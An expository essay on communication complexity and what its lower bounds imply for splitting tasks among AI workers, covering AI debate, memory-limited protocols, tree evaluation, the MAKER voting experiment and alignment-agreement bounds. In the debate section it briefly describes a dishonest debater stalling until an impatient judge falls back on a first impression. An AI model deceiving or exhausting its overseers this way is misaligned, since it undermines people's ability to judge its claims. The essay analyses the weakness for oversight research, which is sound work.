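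However, an honest debater with a true but fragile argument also loses. In the inner product debate, reversing either half changes the conclusion, so ρ is 2 at each of 20 levels and ρ^d is again 1,048,576. The new protocol does no better there than picking at random. It also does badly on contracts, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use as their motivating example, mentioning misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract is sound only if every passage is, so one of a thousand passages can decide the answer, and ρ is 1,000 at the first level. For such tasks, debate still depends on an opponent who can find the bad passage.

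### When the last step is a matter of judgement

An argument about economic policy, unlike one about whether a pixel is dark or light, may end with a question on which sensible people disagree. Doubly-efficient debate partly allows for such disagreement, because its judgements may vary at random. It still requires the debaters to write out their reasoning so that people could, with enough time, check it, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a system reached its conclusion by an intuition it can't spell out.

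Li and colleagues reply that we should distrust any argument that relies on a fuzzy judgement at each step and fails if any one judgement is wrong. Their limit on sensitivity rules out such arguments. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, make a similar point and suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random errors but doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake or if the disagreement is about values.

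### When the debaters are unequal or the judge is impatient

Chen, Kalai and Xi also object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They construct proofs with a single prover for computations whose answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. If errors in one per cent of the judgements cannot change the answer, a false answer must rest on more errors than that, and a few hundred random checks will very probably find one. Much of the protocol ensures that the prover wrote down the right questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi report a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every computation that relies on a black box, because when every judgement matters, the checker has to repeat them all.

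The protocol of Li and colleagues also requires less of the second debater than earlier protocols did. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and doesn't have to know which subclaims are false. Alice's greater ability therefore doesn't help her hide a lie. Bob must still want to win, and Alice must not be able to predict his random picks.

A debate may also take too long. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies debates where debaters reveal features of a question to the judge one by one. Some questions need as many rounds as they have relevant features, and the judge's opinion may keep changing until the end. A dishonest debater can exploit this by stalling until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. Parity has this problem if the debaters reveal one bit at a time, since each new 1 reverses the answer so far.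 The halving debate avoids it by fixing the number of steps at 20 and letting a debater make a claim about half a million pairs at once, which the opponent can then dispute. For an open-ended question, somebody first has to find claims that divide it up as neatly.

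## What small messages cost in steps, memory and errors

Barrington's relay can use three-bit messages because it returns to the input repeatedly. For some problems, the cut inequality gives a minimum number of returns.

### Rereading instead of remembering

Suppose a line of workers reads a file that contains a string x followed by a string y. Each worker reads one bit and hands s bits of notes to the next. At the end of the file the line starts again from the top, and it makes p passes in total. If Alice plays the workers who read x and Bob plays those who read y, the notes pass from her to him p times and back p − 1 times. By the cut inequality,

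(2p − 1) · s ≥ D(f),

and p · s is more than half of D(f).

For the inner product of two strings of a million bits each, D(f) is about a million. A line with 1,000 bits of notes therefore needs at least 500 passes over the two-million-bit file, which means reading at least a billion bits. With a million bits of notes, one pass is enough.

For inner product, the workers can come close to this bound. They use one of their 1,000 bits for the running answer and the other 999 for a piece of one string. In the first half of the first pass, they copy the first 999 bits of x. In the second half, they combine these with the first 999 bits of y, update the running answer, and then copy the next 999 bits of y. In the first half of the second pass, they combine those with the matching bits of x, update the answer again, and copy the next 999 bits of x. Each half-pass after the first handles 999 positions,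 so the line finishes after just over 500 passes.

The order of the file also matters. If each bit of x were next to its partner in y, a single pass with two bits of notes would be enough.

### Workers who forget each message

*Overlays and Limited Memory Communication*, by Papakonstantinou, Scheder and Song, studies memoryless protocols, which can model a worker who keeps no notes. Alice sends Bob one message per round, and Bob must either give the answer immediately or forget the message and continue. Such a protocol is measured by the length of its longest message, not the total length of all messages.

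Some problems require very little by this measure. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a million-bit number and want to know whether hers is larger. Alice sends each position and its bit, starting from the left. Bob stops at the first position where his bit differs, and whoever has the 1 there has the larger number. He needn't remember the earlier positions, because he would have stopped if any had differed. Each message takes 21 bits. The same method tests equality without coin flips. For disjointness, Alice can name her free hours one by one until Bob finds one when he is also free. The total can reach about 20 million bits, far more than Alice would need to send her whole string, but Bob never has to hold more than 21 bits at a time.

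Inner product doesn't fit this scheme, because no single position determines the answer and Bob can't keep a running count. Papakonstantinou and colleagues prove that some message must have at least n/4 − 1/2 bits, or about 250,000 bits for million-bit strings. The proof again uses the table of all inputs.

1. A memoryless protocol amounts to an ordered list of rectangles, each with an answer. The first rectangle that contains the input determines the answer. If the messages have s bits, the list has at most 2^(2s+1) rectangles.
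2. The first rectangle must be uniform, so for inner product it fills at most a share of 2^(−n) of the table. Either its rows or its columns therefore make up at most a share of 2^(−n/2) of all rows or columns.
3. Delete those rows or columns. The second rectangle now comes first in what remains of the table, so it must be uniform there, and the same step applies to it.
4. Each deletion removes at most a share of 2^(−n/2) of the original table, so the list needs at least 2^(n/2) rectangles. Hence 2s + 1 ≥ n/2.

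A single bit of memory changes this. If Bob can remember whether his count is odd or even, Alice can send the positions of her ones one at a time, and 20 bits per message are enough.

One more memory state can make a large difference when Alice and Bob want the number of shared ones modulo 3. If Bob has three states, he can keep the count, and 20-bit messages are again enough. With only two, the protocol that Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe needs messages of about 3,000 bits. It divides the strings into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits. Alice goes through all 3^1,000 (about 10^477) possible lists of the blocks' remainders. For each list, she sends Bob her blocks one at a time, each with the full list, and Bob uses his two states to remember whether the list has been right so far.

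With no limit on the number of rounds, Bob could compute any function of two strings of a million bits each with one bit of memory and 21-bit messages. Alice knows x, so she can spell out, bit by bit, every string y for which the answer would be "yes". Bob uses his one bit of memory to record whether the current string still matches his own. For strings of 100 bits, this can take about 10^32 messages. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore stop a protocol after w · 2^s rounds, where w is the number of memory states.

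With that limit and messages as long as a fixed power of log n, three memory states are enough for everything in AC⁰. Five states are enough for exactly those problems that two opposing debaters could settle in front of Alice and Bob if everyone's messages together stayed within a fixed power of log n, and any larger fixed number of states adds nothing. The proof for five states uses Barrington's theorem.

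### Evaluating a tree without storing its messages

A person or machine that plays every worker in a tree must store each message until it is used. In the tree evaluation problem, each leaf holds a message of b bits, and each worker above combines two messages into one of the same length by an arbitrary rule. The aim is to find the message at the top using as little memory as possible. The obvious method finishes one branch, stores its message and then works on the other. By the time it reaches the bottom, it may be storing a message for every level, so a tree with h levels needs about h · b bits of memory. With 1,000 levels and 1,000-bit messages, that is a million bits.

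The researchers who proposed the problem thought it plausible that no method could do much better. If they had been right, some problems in P would have needed more memory than any fixed multiple of log n. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that needs only on the order of b + h log b bits, or about 11,000 in the example, ignoring constants. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) reports that it is still open whether memory proportional to log n is enough.

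The Cook–Mertz method writes on memory that is already full. It adds new values to registers that hold other data and later subtracts them, which restores the data. Take a worker who computes the AND of two one-bit messages, with registers that hold remainders after division by 5. Suppose the first two registers contain 3 and 4, left over from work elsewhere in the tree, and both branches have the message 1. The machine multiplies the old contents by 1, 2, 4 and 3 in turn. Each time, it adds the branches' messages and multiplies the two registers together:

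| Old contents multiplied by | First register | Second register | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 1 → 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 + 1 → 2 | 8 + 1 → 4 | 8 → 3 |
| 4 | 12 + 1 → 3 | 16 + 1 → 2 | 6 → 1 |
| 3 | 9 + 1 → 0 | 12 + 1 → 3 | 0 |

The machine adds four times each product to a third register. The total is 4 × (0 + 3 + 1 + 0) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, the AND of the two messages. The old contents don't affect the result. Every term that contains an old value cancels, because 1 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 10 and 1² + 2² + 4² + 3² = 30 are both divisible by 5.

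Every level of the tree can therefore use the same three registers. At each level, the machine only has to store which multiplier it is using, which branch it is working on, and whether it is adding or subtracting. For longer messages, polynomials replace the simple product, and the machine needs more multipliers.

The method takes much longer than the obvious one because the machine never stores a branch's message on its own, so it has to recompute the message every time it adds or subtracts it. With four multipliers, it computes each branch's message eight times. In a tree with 20 levels of AND gates, the machine reads each leaf 8^20 (about 10^18) times.

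Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, calculate that for an input of length n, the number of steps grows roughly as n^(log log n), which is faster than any fixed power of n. Their own method uses more memory to avoid some recomputation. It cuts the tree into shallow subtrees and stores all the messages entering the current subtree, again by adding them to registers that are already full. For any ε above zero, it uses about (log n)^(1+ε) bits of memory, and the number of steps is about n^(1/ε) times a fixed power of n. Reducing ε from 1/2 to 1/4 saves memory but multiplies the number of steps by about n².

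### A trillion steps in ten million bits

The Cook–Mertz method also applies to computations that don't look like trees. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation of t steps can run in memory of the order of

√(t log t).

The theorem is about multitape Turing machines, whose memory is several tapes that the machine moves along one cell at a time. The proof works as follows, with some technical details left out.

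1. Cut the run into time blocks of b steps, and cut the tapes into blocks of b cells. The machine moves at most one cell per step, so during one time block it can reach only a few tape blocks.
2. Treat each time block as a worker who simulates b steps. This worker needs the machine's state at the end of the previous time block, and the contents of the tape blocks as the machine last left them.
3. Trace these pieces back to the start of the run. This gives a tree with up to about t/b levels and messages of about b bits. If several later workers need the result of one time block, that block appears several times in the tree.
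4. Nobody knows in advance which tape blocks the machine will visit, so try every possible pattern of movements. Writing down a pattern takes only a few bits per time block. A worker who finds that the pattern is wrong reports "fail", and every worker above passes this on.
5. Evaluate each tree with the Cook–Mertz method, which takes about b + (t/b) · log b bits.

The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores up to t/b messages of b bits each, or t bits in total, so dividing the run into blocks does not save memory by itself. The Cook–Mertz method uses the least memory when b is about √(t log t).

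For a run of 10^12 steps, ignoring constants, each block has about 6.3 million steps and the tree has about 158,000 levels. The registers take 6.3 million bits and tracking the position in the tree takes another 3.6 million, for a total of about ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the previous record as a 1977 bound of t/log t, which comes to about 25 billion bits in this example.

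The simulation is very slow because it evaluates the polynomial at each node of the tree by adding up a term for every possible input to that node, which takes a number of steps exponential in b. Henzinger and colleagues give the total running time as 2^(O(√(t log t))). For t = 10^12, again ignoring constants, that is about 2 to the power of 6.3 million, a number with 1.9 million digits. Williams leaves open whether a less extreme tradeoff between time and memory is possible.

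Some problems can be solved in far fewer steps. A two-tape machine can compute the inner product of two strings of 10^11 bits in fewer than 10^12 steps by copying one string to the second tape. With ten million bits of notes, the line of workers described earlier needs about 5,000 passes, or 10^15 reads. That is slow, but still much faster than Williams's simulation, which has to work for every computation.

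The theorem also doesn't show that short messages are enough. In the example, each worker in the tree receives and sends messages of millions of bits. Shorter blocks make the messages shorter but the tree deeper. With blocks of 1,000 steps, the tree has a billion levels, and tracking the position in it takes about ten billion bits.

Williams's proof also does not cover machines that can jump to any address in memory, as a worker with pointers can, because one time block could then depend on very many earlier ones. Henzinger and colleagues note that OpenAI has since proved that about t^(4/5) bits are enough for such machines. For 10^12 steps, that is about four billion bits, ignoring logarithmic factors.

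### How errors build up and how votes remove them

All these constructions assume that nobody makes a mistake. A Barrington relay for a circuit with ten levels can have 1,048,576 workers. If each worker fails once in 1,000 steps, the chance that the whole relay runs without a mistake is below 10^(−455). At one failure in a million steps, the chance is 35 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the workers must fail only about once in ten million steps. The short messages make the problem worse, because all five states are legitimate messages and a worker who receives the wrong one cannot tell.

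Repetition can help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule in which several workers do the same step independently, and voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong throughout. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The step therefore comes out right with probability

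1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and a task of N steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power N.

If each vote is right 99.9 per cent of the time and an answer must lead by two votes to win, a million steps finish without error about 35 per cent of the time. With a required lead of three, they do so 99.9 per cent of the time. The billion steps of the 500-pass inner product line need a lead of four for the same reliability. Each thousandfold increase in steps raises the required lead by one vote. The votes on a step can take place at the same time, and voting does not lengthen the messages because only the winning answer goes to the next worker.

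Voting works much better on small steps than on large ones. If a worker does 1,000 steps at once and gets each right 99 per cent of the time, it gets the whole sequence right about once in 23,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost of reaching a given reliability rises exponentially with the number of steps per worker. This argument for factored computation does not depend on how much a worker can read.

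The calculation assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If the wording of one step misleads most of them, more votes make the result worse. When each vote is right only 40 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten does so less than 2 per cent of the time. One such step among a million barely changes the average error rate, but it can ruin the task.

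### The MAKER experiment

Meyerson and colleagues tested the voting rule with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, leading models that wrote out the whole solution had a high success rate only up to five or six disks.

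In MAKER, each call to a language model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current arrangement of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting arrangement, and the program passes both to the next call. The researchers first measured several models' error rates on samples of single steps and estimated the cost of solving the whole puzzle with each model. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because they expected it to be cheaper than the other proprietary models, even those that made fewer errors. A lead of three votes was enough to meet their target of a 95 per cent chance of success.

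The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, though one step took 18 rounds. Nearly all the cost therefore came from the first three rounds.

The errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. The researchers found many more such steps when they accepted long answers and used a program to repair badly formatted ones. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about once in 1,000 for short answers. Because long answers were rare, discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that fewer steps had several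 wrong votes.

The puzzle suits this kind of splitting unusually well. There are 3^20 ways to arrange 20 disks on three pegs, so 32 bits are enough to record the result of all earlier moves. With the previous move included, the next worker needs fewer than 40 bits. Communication lower bounds are no obstacle here, because the whole state of the problem fits into one short message. The strategy also determines exactly one right move at each step, so a program can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. Splitting does not reduce the depth, because each move needs the arrangement that the last one left. If every round of votes took a second, the run would last at least twelve days.

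Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. They were testing whether models can carry out a known plan over a very long run, not whether they can find one. They leave open whether there are important problems that cannot be split into such small steps, or that would take too much computation to split. In preliminary experiments, they had models propose ways to split the multiplication of long numbers, while other models voted on the proposals and the results. They call the outcome promising.

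## Whether the hard cases resemble real tasks

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle splits easily because 40 bits carry everything the next worker needs. Computing an inner product across a bad cut is the opposite extreme, because no summary much shorter than the whole string is enough. How much the lower bounds matter for factored computation depends on where ordinary tasks, such as reviewing a contract or planning a transit network, fall between the two.

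### Most functions are hard on most inputs

A worst-case bound would be of little use if hard inputs were rare, but they are common for inner product. Even a protocol that is right on only 51 per cent of random inputs saves at most twelve bits. A counting argument gives a similar result for almost every function of two n-bit strings.

1. A protocol of c bits has fewer than 2^c points at which somebody speaks. The rule at each point is a table with one bit for each of the speaker's 2ⁿ possible strings. There are therefore at most about 2^(2^(c+n)) protocols.
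2. Choose a function by flipping a coin for each of the 4ⁿ cells in its table of answers. The chance that a given protocol is right on at least 60 per cent of the cells is at most 2^(−0.028 · 4ⁿ).
3. If c is at most n − 6, there are only about 2^(0.016 · 4ⁿ) protocols. The chance that any of them reaches 60 per cent is therefore at most about 2^(−0.012 · 4ⁿ), which is below 2^(−12,000) even for strings of ten bits.

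But almost none of these functions are tasks that anyone could describe. The truth table for a function of two 20-bit strings has 2^40 one-bit entries and would fill 137 gigabytes. A page of 3,000 characters can describe at most 2^24,000 different tasks, a tiny fraction of the 2^(2^40) possible functions. Some functions that are easy to describe still require a lot of communication, such as inner product, which can be defined in one line.

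### Disjointness is cheaper when the inputs are unrelated

Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a coin for every hour in their calendars to decide whether it is free. With 100 hours, the chance that they share no free hour is (3/4)^100, or about 3 in ten trillion, so they can answer "we can meet" without exchanging a bit and almost never be wrong. As Roughgarden points out, a hard distribution must make both answers reasonably likely.

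If the calendars are busier, and each of 1,048,576 hours is free with a probability of about 0.0008, roughly half of all pairs of calendars share a free hour. But Alice then has only about 850 free hours, which she can list in about 17,000 bits. If both people had many more free hours, they would almost certainly share one, and if they had fewer, Alice's list would be shorter.

The √n bound that Hunter and colleagues prove for independent calendars holds however irregular the distributions are. Let ε be the share of errors that Alice and Bob accept. If disjoint calendars are rarer than about ε, they can simply answer that they can meet. Otherwise, they use the following method:

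1. Before the conversation, draw about √(n/log(1/ε)) calendars from Alice's distribution, and let U be the set of hours that are free in at least one of them.
2. Form a group of all Alice's possible calendars whose free hours lie inside U, and a group of all Bob's whose free hours lie outside U. No calendar in her group overlaps with any in his.
3. Some choice of U makes neither group too unlikely. If very few of Alice's calendars fitted inside U, the random draws would hardly ever all have landed there. And because disjoint pairs are fairly common, Bob's calendar has a reasonable chance of avoiding all the draws.
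4. Either U or its complement contains at most half of the hours. If the person whose group belongs to that half has a calendar in the group, the remaining hours can't contain an overlap. Otherwise, Alice and Bob rule out that group and try another pair of groups.
5. There may be very many attempts, but Alice and Bob can identify the outcome in on the order of √(n log(1/ε)) bits. They then repeat the method on the remaining half of the hours, which costs about 0.7 times as much, and so on.

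Real inputs are often related. Two departments' files about the same project, for example, reveal a lot about each other. Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck (2015), in *Correlation in Hard Distributions in Communication Complexity*, measure the relation by mutual information, the average number of bits that one input reveals about the other. If this is at most k bits, the hardest distribution for disjointness costs on the order of

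√(n(k + 1)).

For a million hours, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 bits for independent calendars, about 10,000 for k = 100, and a million when k is close to n. Hunter and colleagues also reduce the factor in the upper bound that depends on the error rate. For an error rate of one per cent, it falls from 10,000 to 10.

Correlation makes hard distributions possible, but not every correlated distribution is hard. If two people know that their calendars are identical, the calendars have as much mutual information as possible, yet each person can answer any question about them without talking to the other.

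For some functions, the gap between independent and worst-case inputs is much wider. Suppose Alice holds a point and Bob holds a line in a finite geometry where any two points lie on exactly one common line. They want to know whether her point is on his line. Bottesch and colleagues report that this takes a constant number of bits if the inputs are independent, but on the order of n bits in the worst case. They also prove that some functions that require a number of bits proportional to n in the worst case need only about log n bits unless the inputs share at least n/1,000 bits of information. A manager therefore can't infer how much communication a task typically needs from its worst case without knowing how the workers' inputs are related.

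### When an approximate answer is enough

Suppose two reviewers have each marked the same million documents as relevant or irrelevant, and want to estimate how often they disagree. The number of disagreements is the Hamming distance between their strings of marks. They can use shared random bits to pick 10,000 documents, and one reviewer can send the other her marks on these. Their estimate will be within one percentage point of the true rate about 95 per cent of the time, and a larger collection wouldn't require a larger sample for the same accuracy.

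Halving the error requires sampling four times as many documents, since an error of at most γ · n takes about 1/γ² bits. To get within √n (here 1,000 documents) of the true number, the reviewers would need a sample as large as the whole collection.

The Gap-Hamming problem can be used to test whether a cleverer method could avoid this. Alice and Bob know that their strings differ in either fewer than n/2 − √n or more than n/2 + √n positions, and must determine which. Piotr Indyk and David Woodruff proposed the problem in the early 2000s. In 2011, Amit Chakrabarti and Oded Regev proved that Alice and Bob must exchange on the order of n bits to solve it, however many rounds they use. The problem is hard even for uniformly random strings. Two random strings of a million bits typically differ in 500,000 positions, give or take 500, so Alice and Bob must detect deviations from n/2 that are not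 much larger than those that arise by chance.

Few decisions about policy or design depend on differences this small, and rough estimates require little communication. But being able to tolerate a rough estimate doesn't help when the decision depends on a single position. Sampling can estimate the fraction of hours when two people are both free, but if they have only one such hour in a million, it will almost certainly miss it.

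### Combining many hard answers

If a final answer is an average of many subanswers, it can survive some errors. It is most fragile when it depends on whether the number of "yes" subanswers is odd, since each error then reverses it. Inner product has this structure: Alice and Bob can cut their strings into 1,000 blocks, find the inner product of each block, and take the parity of the results. XOR lemmas bound how well anyone can do at such combinations. (XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the parity of two bits.)

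The lemmas measure success by the advantage, which is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time has an advantage of 1/2. If errors are independent, the advantages multiply, which makes large parity trees unreliable. The parity of ten such subanswers has an advantage of only 1/1,024.

But Alice and Bob may work on all the questions at once, so their errors needn't be independent. If two answers are always wrong at the same time, the errors cancel and the parity is always right. An XOR lemma must rule out every strategy of this kind.

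Iyer and Rao (2024), in *XOR Lemmas for Communication via Marginal Information*, consider a function for which every protocol of C bits has an advantage below 1/2 on its worst input. They prove that for some constant κ, a protocol that computes the parity of n separate instances with at most

κ · C · √n / log(C · n)

bits has an advantage below e^(−κn). For a comparable budget, earlier work had shown only that the advantage stays below 1/2.

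The result is limited by the √n in its budget, because one might expect n hard questions to need about n times as many bits as one question. For 10,000 questions, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the lemma covers teams that can exchange 100 times C bits. It doesn't rule out a team doing well with 1,000 times C bits. Iyer and Rao prove nearly optimal bounds for independent inputs and for protocols with a limited number of rounds.

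The lemma also requires C to be larger than some constant. Suppose each question asks only whether Alice's bit and Bob's bit differ. Alice can send the parity of all her bits and Bob can announce the combined answer, so two bits are enough no matter how many questions are combined.

Real questions rarely depend on the parity of many subanswers. One exception is a series of appeals in which each court may reverse the one below, where the first ruling stands if the number of reversals is even. More often, the conclusion depends on the balance of many subanswers or on a few decisive ones, so XOR lemmas describe a way of combining results that is unusually sensitive to errors.

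### Wentworth's case against factoring

In 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people can't split intellectual problems well enough to rely on factoring as a general way of aligning AI. He presented this as his intuition rather than his considered view, and based it on how companies work rather than on theorems. He agrees that production lines and competitive markets split many problems well. But a plan to align AI by factoring has to split every subproblem it meets, and one that people can't split may be enough to ruin it. If a plan has 500 subproblems and people have an independent 99 per cent chance of splitting each one, their chance of splitting all of them is less than one per cent.

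One of Wentworth's examples is a contract written by a business owner and a lawyer together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that one person who knew both would usually write a much better contract. This resembles the index problem. If the lawyer knows which questions to ask, a few short answers may be enough. But if neither of them can tell which of the owner's plans matter legally, the owner has to describe them all.

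Another participant in the discussion had seen the same difficulty in engineering teams. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared once somebody understood what the customer really needed. Ten engineers had to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge of the project overlapped heavily. He thought the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

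Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, replied that HCH has advantages over human organisations. Economists trace many inefficiencies in firms and markets to conflicting interests, whereas copies of one person share the same goals. An HCH tree also has unlimited free labour for coordination. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH, but wanted to know why these advantages wouldn't be enough.

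Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a house whose members spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating which activities were safe enough. They then agreed that each person would pay the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. They already trusted each other to be honest about risks, and the price helped because it replaced a long explanation with a number.

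Communication complexity partly answers Wei Dai's question. Alice and Bob share a goal and can think for as long as they like, yet they still need to exchange about n bits to compute inner product. Shared goals and free labour therefore can't make up for limited communication between two groups that hold fixed parts of the input. Free labour can help if it allows more messages or if workers may reread the input.

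Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a team of AI copies has to develop a sophisticated procedure only once, whereas an organisation has to train each new employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that proposals which depend on it should make it central and test it with people. A better procedure can bring the amount a team communicates closer to the lower bound, but not below it.

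Shah also argued that amplification could use strategies that no human organisation can, because of its size. After 100 rounds in which each agent can ask two subquestions, the system approximates an organisation with 2^100 members. Wentworth replied that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Neither had evidence from organisations anywhere near that size. Lower bounds can't settle the disagreement, because they prove only that some problems are hard to split under certain conditions. Wentworth's argument also requires that aligning AI involves at least one such problem and that people can't find a way around it.

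### Knowledge that the input doesn't contain

Some tasks are hard to split even though the input is short. In an example from Wei Dai, a person has learned to translate by reading many English phrases with their French translations. They may be unable to explain what they have learned, and can use it only by reading a whole sentence and translating it. If no worker may see the whole sentence, the group can't use this knowledge.

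Translating a twenty-word sentence seems to require little communication. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 take about 266 bits, so if Alice has the first ten, she can send them to Bob in 133 bits. Bob can then translate the sentence perfectly, because in the model he has unlimited ability and knows the function completely. Go seems to require similarly little communication. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so Alice can describe half of the board in fewer than 290 bits. Bob then finds a perfect move, however much calculation that takes.

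The two-party model leaves out a limit that matters for real workers. Suppose they can apply a function only to texts of at most two words. If the function is arbitrary, its values on all two-word phrases give no information about its value on a 20-word sentence, however many workers or messages there are. Language is more regular, so a group could recover the meanings of words and some of the grammar. It would have more trouble with a pun that depends on both ends of a sentence.

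Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to keep splitting tasks, even if the translations get worse with each round and the group eventually knows no French and can only recommend a dictionary. Another part of the system, which needn't be as simple as the workers, could store what the group learns from outside sources. He acknowledges that using outside sources has risks as well as benefits.

A communication bound can overstate how hard a task is to split, because the inputs that make the bound high may never occur in practice. It can also understate the difficulty, because a low bound assumes that whoever receives the right bits can work out the answer from them.

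### Agreement between people and AI systems

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has applied communication bounds to alignment itself. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, each with a value between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them have expectations for each objective that differ by at most ε. Nayebi's general lower bound is on the order of

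M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. It applies to the worst choice of objectives and private information.

The proof uses agents who hold uniformly random numbers and have to agree on a sum. With two agents, this takes log(1/ε) bits. For example, suppose Alice holds x and Bob holds y, both between 0 and 1, and the objective is (x + y)/2.

1. After the conversation, let a be the average of all values of x that fit the transcript, and b the average of all such values of y. Alice then expects (x + b)/2 and Bob expects (a + y)/2.
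2. If they always agree to within ε, the difference between x − a and y − b is at most 2ε for every pair that fits the transcript. The possible values of x must therefore lie within 4ε of each other, and so must those of y.
3. Each transcript then covers at most a share of 16ε² of all pairs, so the conversation takes at least 2 log₂(1/ε) − 4 bits.

For ε = 0.01, this is at least ten bits. Twelve are enough, because each person can use six bits to report which of 64 equal intervals contains their number.

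The factor N² comes from applying the two-agent bound to every pair of agents separately. This is justified only if no message can help several pairs at once. Suppose ten agents want to agree on the average of ten numbers to within 0.001. The two-agent bound is 16 bits, which adds up to 720 bits for 45 pairs. But nine agents can each send an 11-bit report to the tenth, who works out the average and sends each of them an 11-bit reply. That takes 198 bits, and the total grows in proportion to N. With 1,000 agents, no messages are needed, because each number changes the average by at most 0.001. Nayebi also notes that if AI systems have to agree only with people and not with one another, the dependence on N is linear.

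The factor M is better justified if the objectives are independent, but it is modest for realistic lists. For one person and one AI system, with ε = 0.01, a thousand independent objectives of this kind take between about 9,300 and 12,000 bits, or roughly 250 words of text. The communication required becomes prohibitive only when M is enormous, for example if every possible state of the world has its own objective and what people want in one state gives no information about what they want in any other. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, concludes that designers should compress objectives or choose a small set of them.

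A commenter suggested that AI systems could learn most human values from their training text, and would then need only a little more information to pick them out. Nayebi replied that the bound applies no matter where the system gets the bits. The commenter pointed out that some bits are much easier to get than others, since 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10^15 bits. The bound counts all bits equally, so we can't use it to work out how many questions people would have to answer.

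Agreement is also easier than finding the right answer. If Alice and Bob hold random strings and the objective is their inner product mod 2, each almost always expects a value of 1/2, so they agree before exchanging any bits, although neither knows the answer.

Nayebi's 2026 paper also proves a bound that grows with D, the number of possible states:

M · N² · (D · ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. This bound needs stronger assumptions. Each bit of a message may change the relative likelihood of two states only by a limited factor, and the agents must first construct a shared set of initial beliefs by a particular method. The factor D comes from this first stage. Once agents share their initial beliefs, a method by Aaronson brings them to agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. Agents who start with different beliefs may need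 some such first stage, but the theorem doesn't show that every way of doing it costs as much.

Nayebi gives an example in which two agents with limited computing power have one objective, already share their initial beliefs, and need to agree only to within 1/2. The number of calculations is around 10^(10^13). But this is an upper bound for a protocol that closely imitates ideal reasoners, so it doesn't rule out agreeing with far fewer calculations.

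## Whether message limits explain the failures of real teams

Communication complexity lower bounds assume workers who use every bit perfectly. A real team may fail because its messages were too short, but it may also fail because its members sent the wrong facts, misread the right ones or stopped too early. Longer messages help only in the first case.

Ought ran into this ambiguity in 2018 with a game called relay programming. Each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed code and notes to someone who had never seen it. Teams solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. That player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a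 fast test for prime numbers. Notes could be any length, so the limits were how much the next player could read and how well earlier players had chosen what to write. The organisers couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the poor results.

### What a true communication limit looks like

In a few tasks, we can calculate how much of a failure the message limit explains. Suppose Alice holds a table of 64 random yes-or-no entries and may send Bob 16 bits before she knows which entry he needs. Her message carries on average at most a quarter of a bit of information about each entry. By the argument used for the index problem, Bob can be right at most 78.5 per cent of the time, whatever strategy they use. If they score 60 per cent, the message limit accounts for at least 21.5 points of the 40-point shortfall, and wasted bits account for at most 18.5.

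Most tasks have no such formula, so an experimenter has to compare conditions:

- Give one worker all the facts. If that worker fails too, the task is hard for reasons that have nothing to do with communication.
- Record which facts arrive. If the reader had everything it needed and still got the answer wrong, longer messages are not the remedy.
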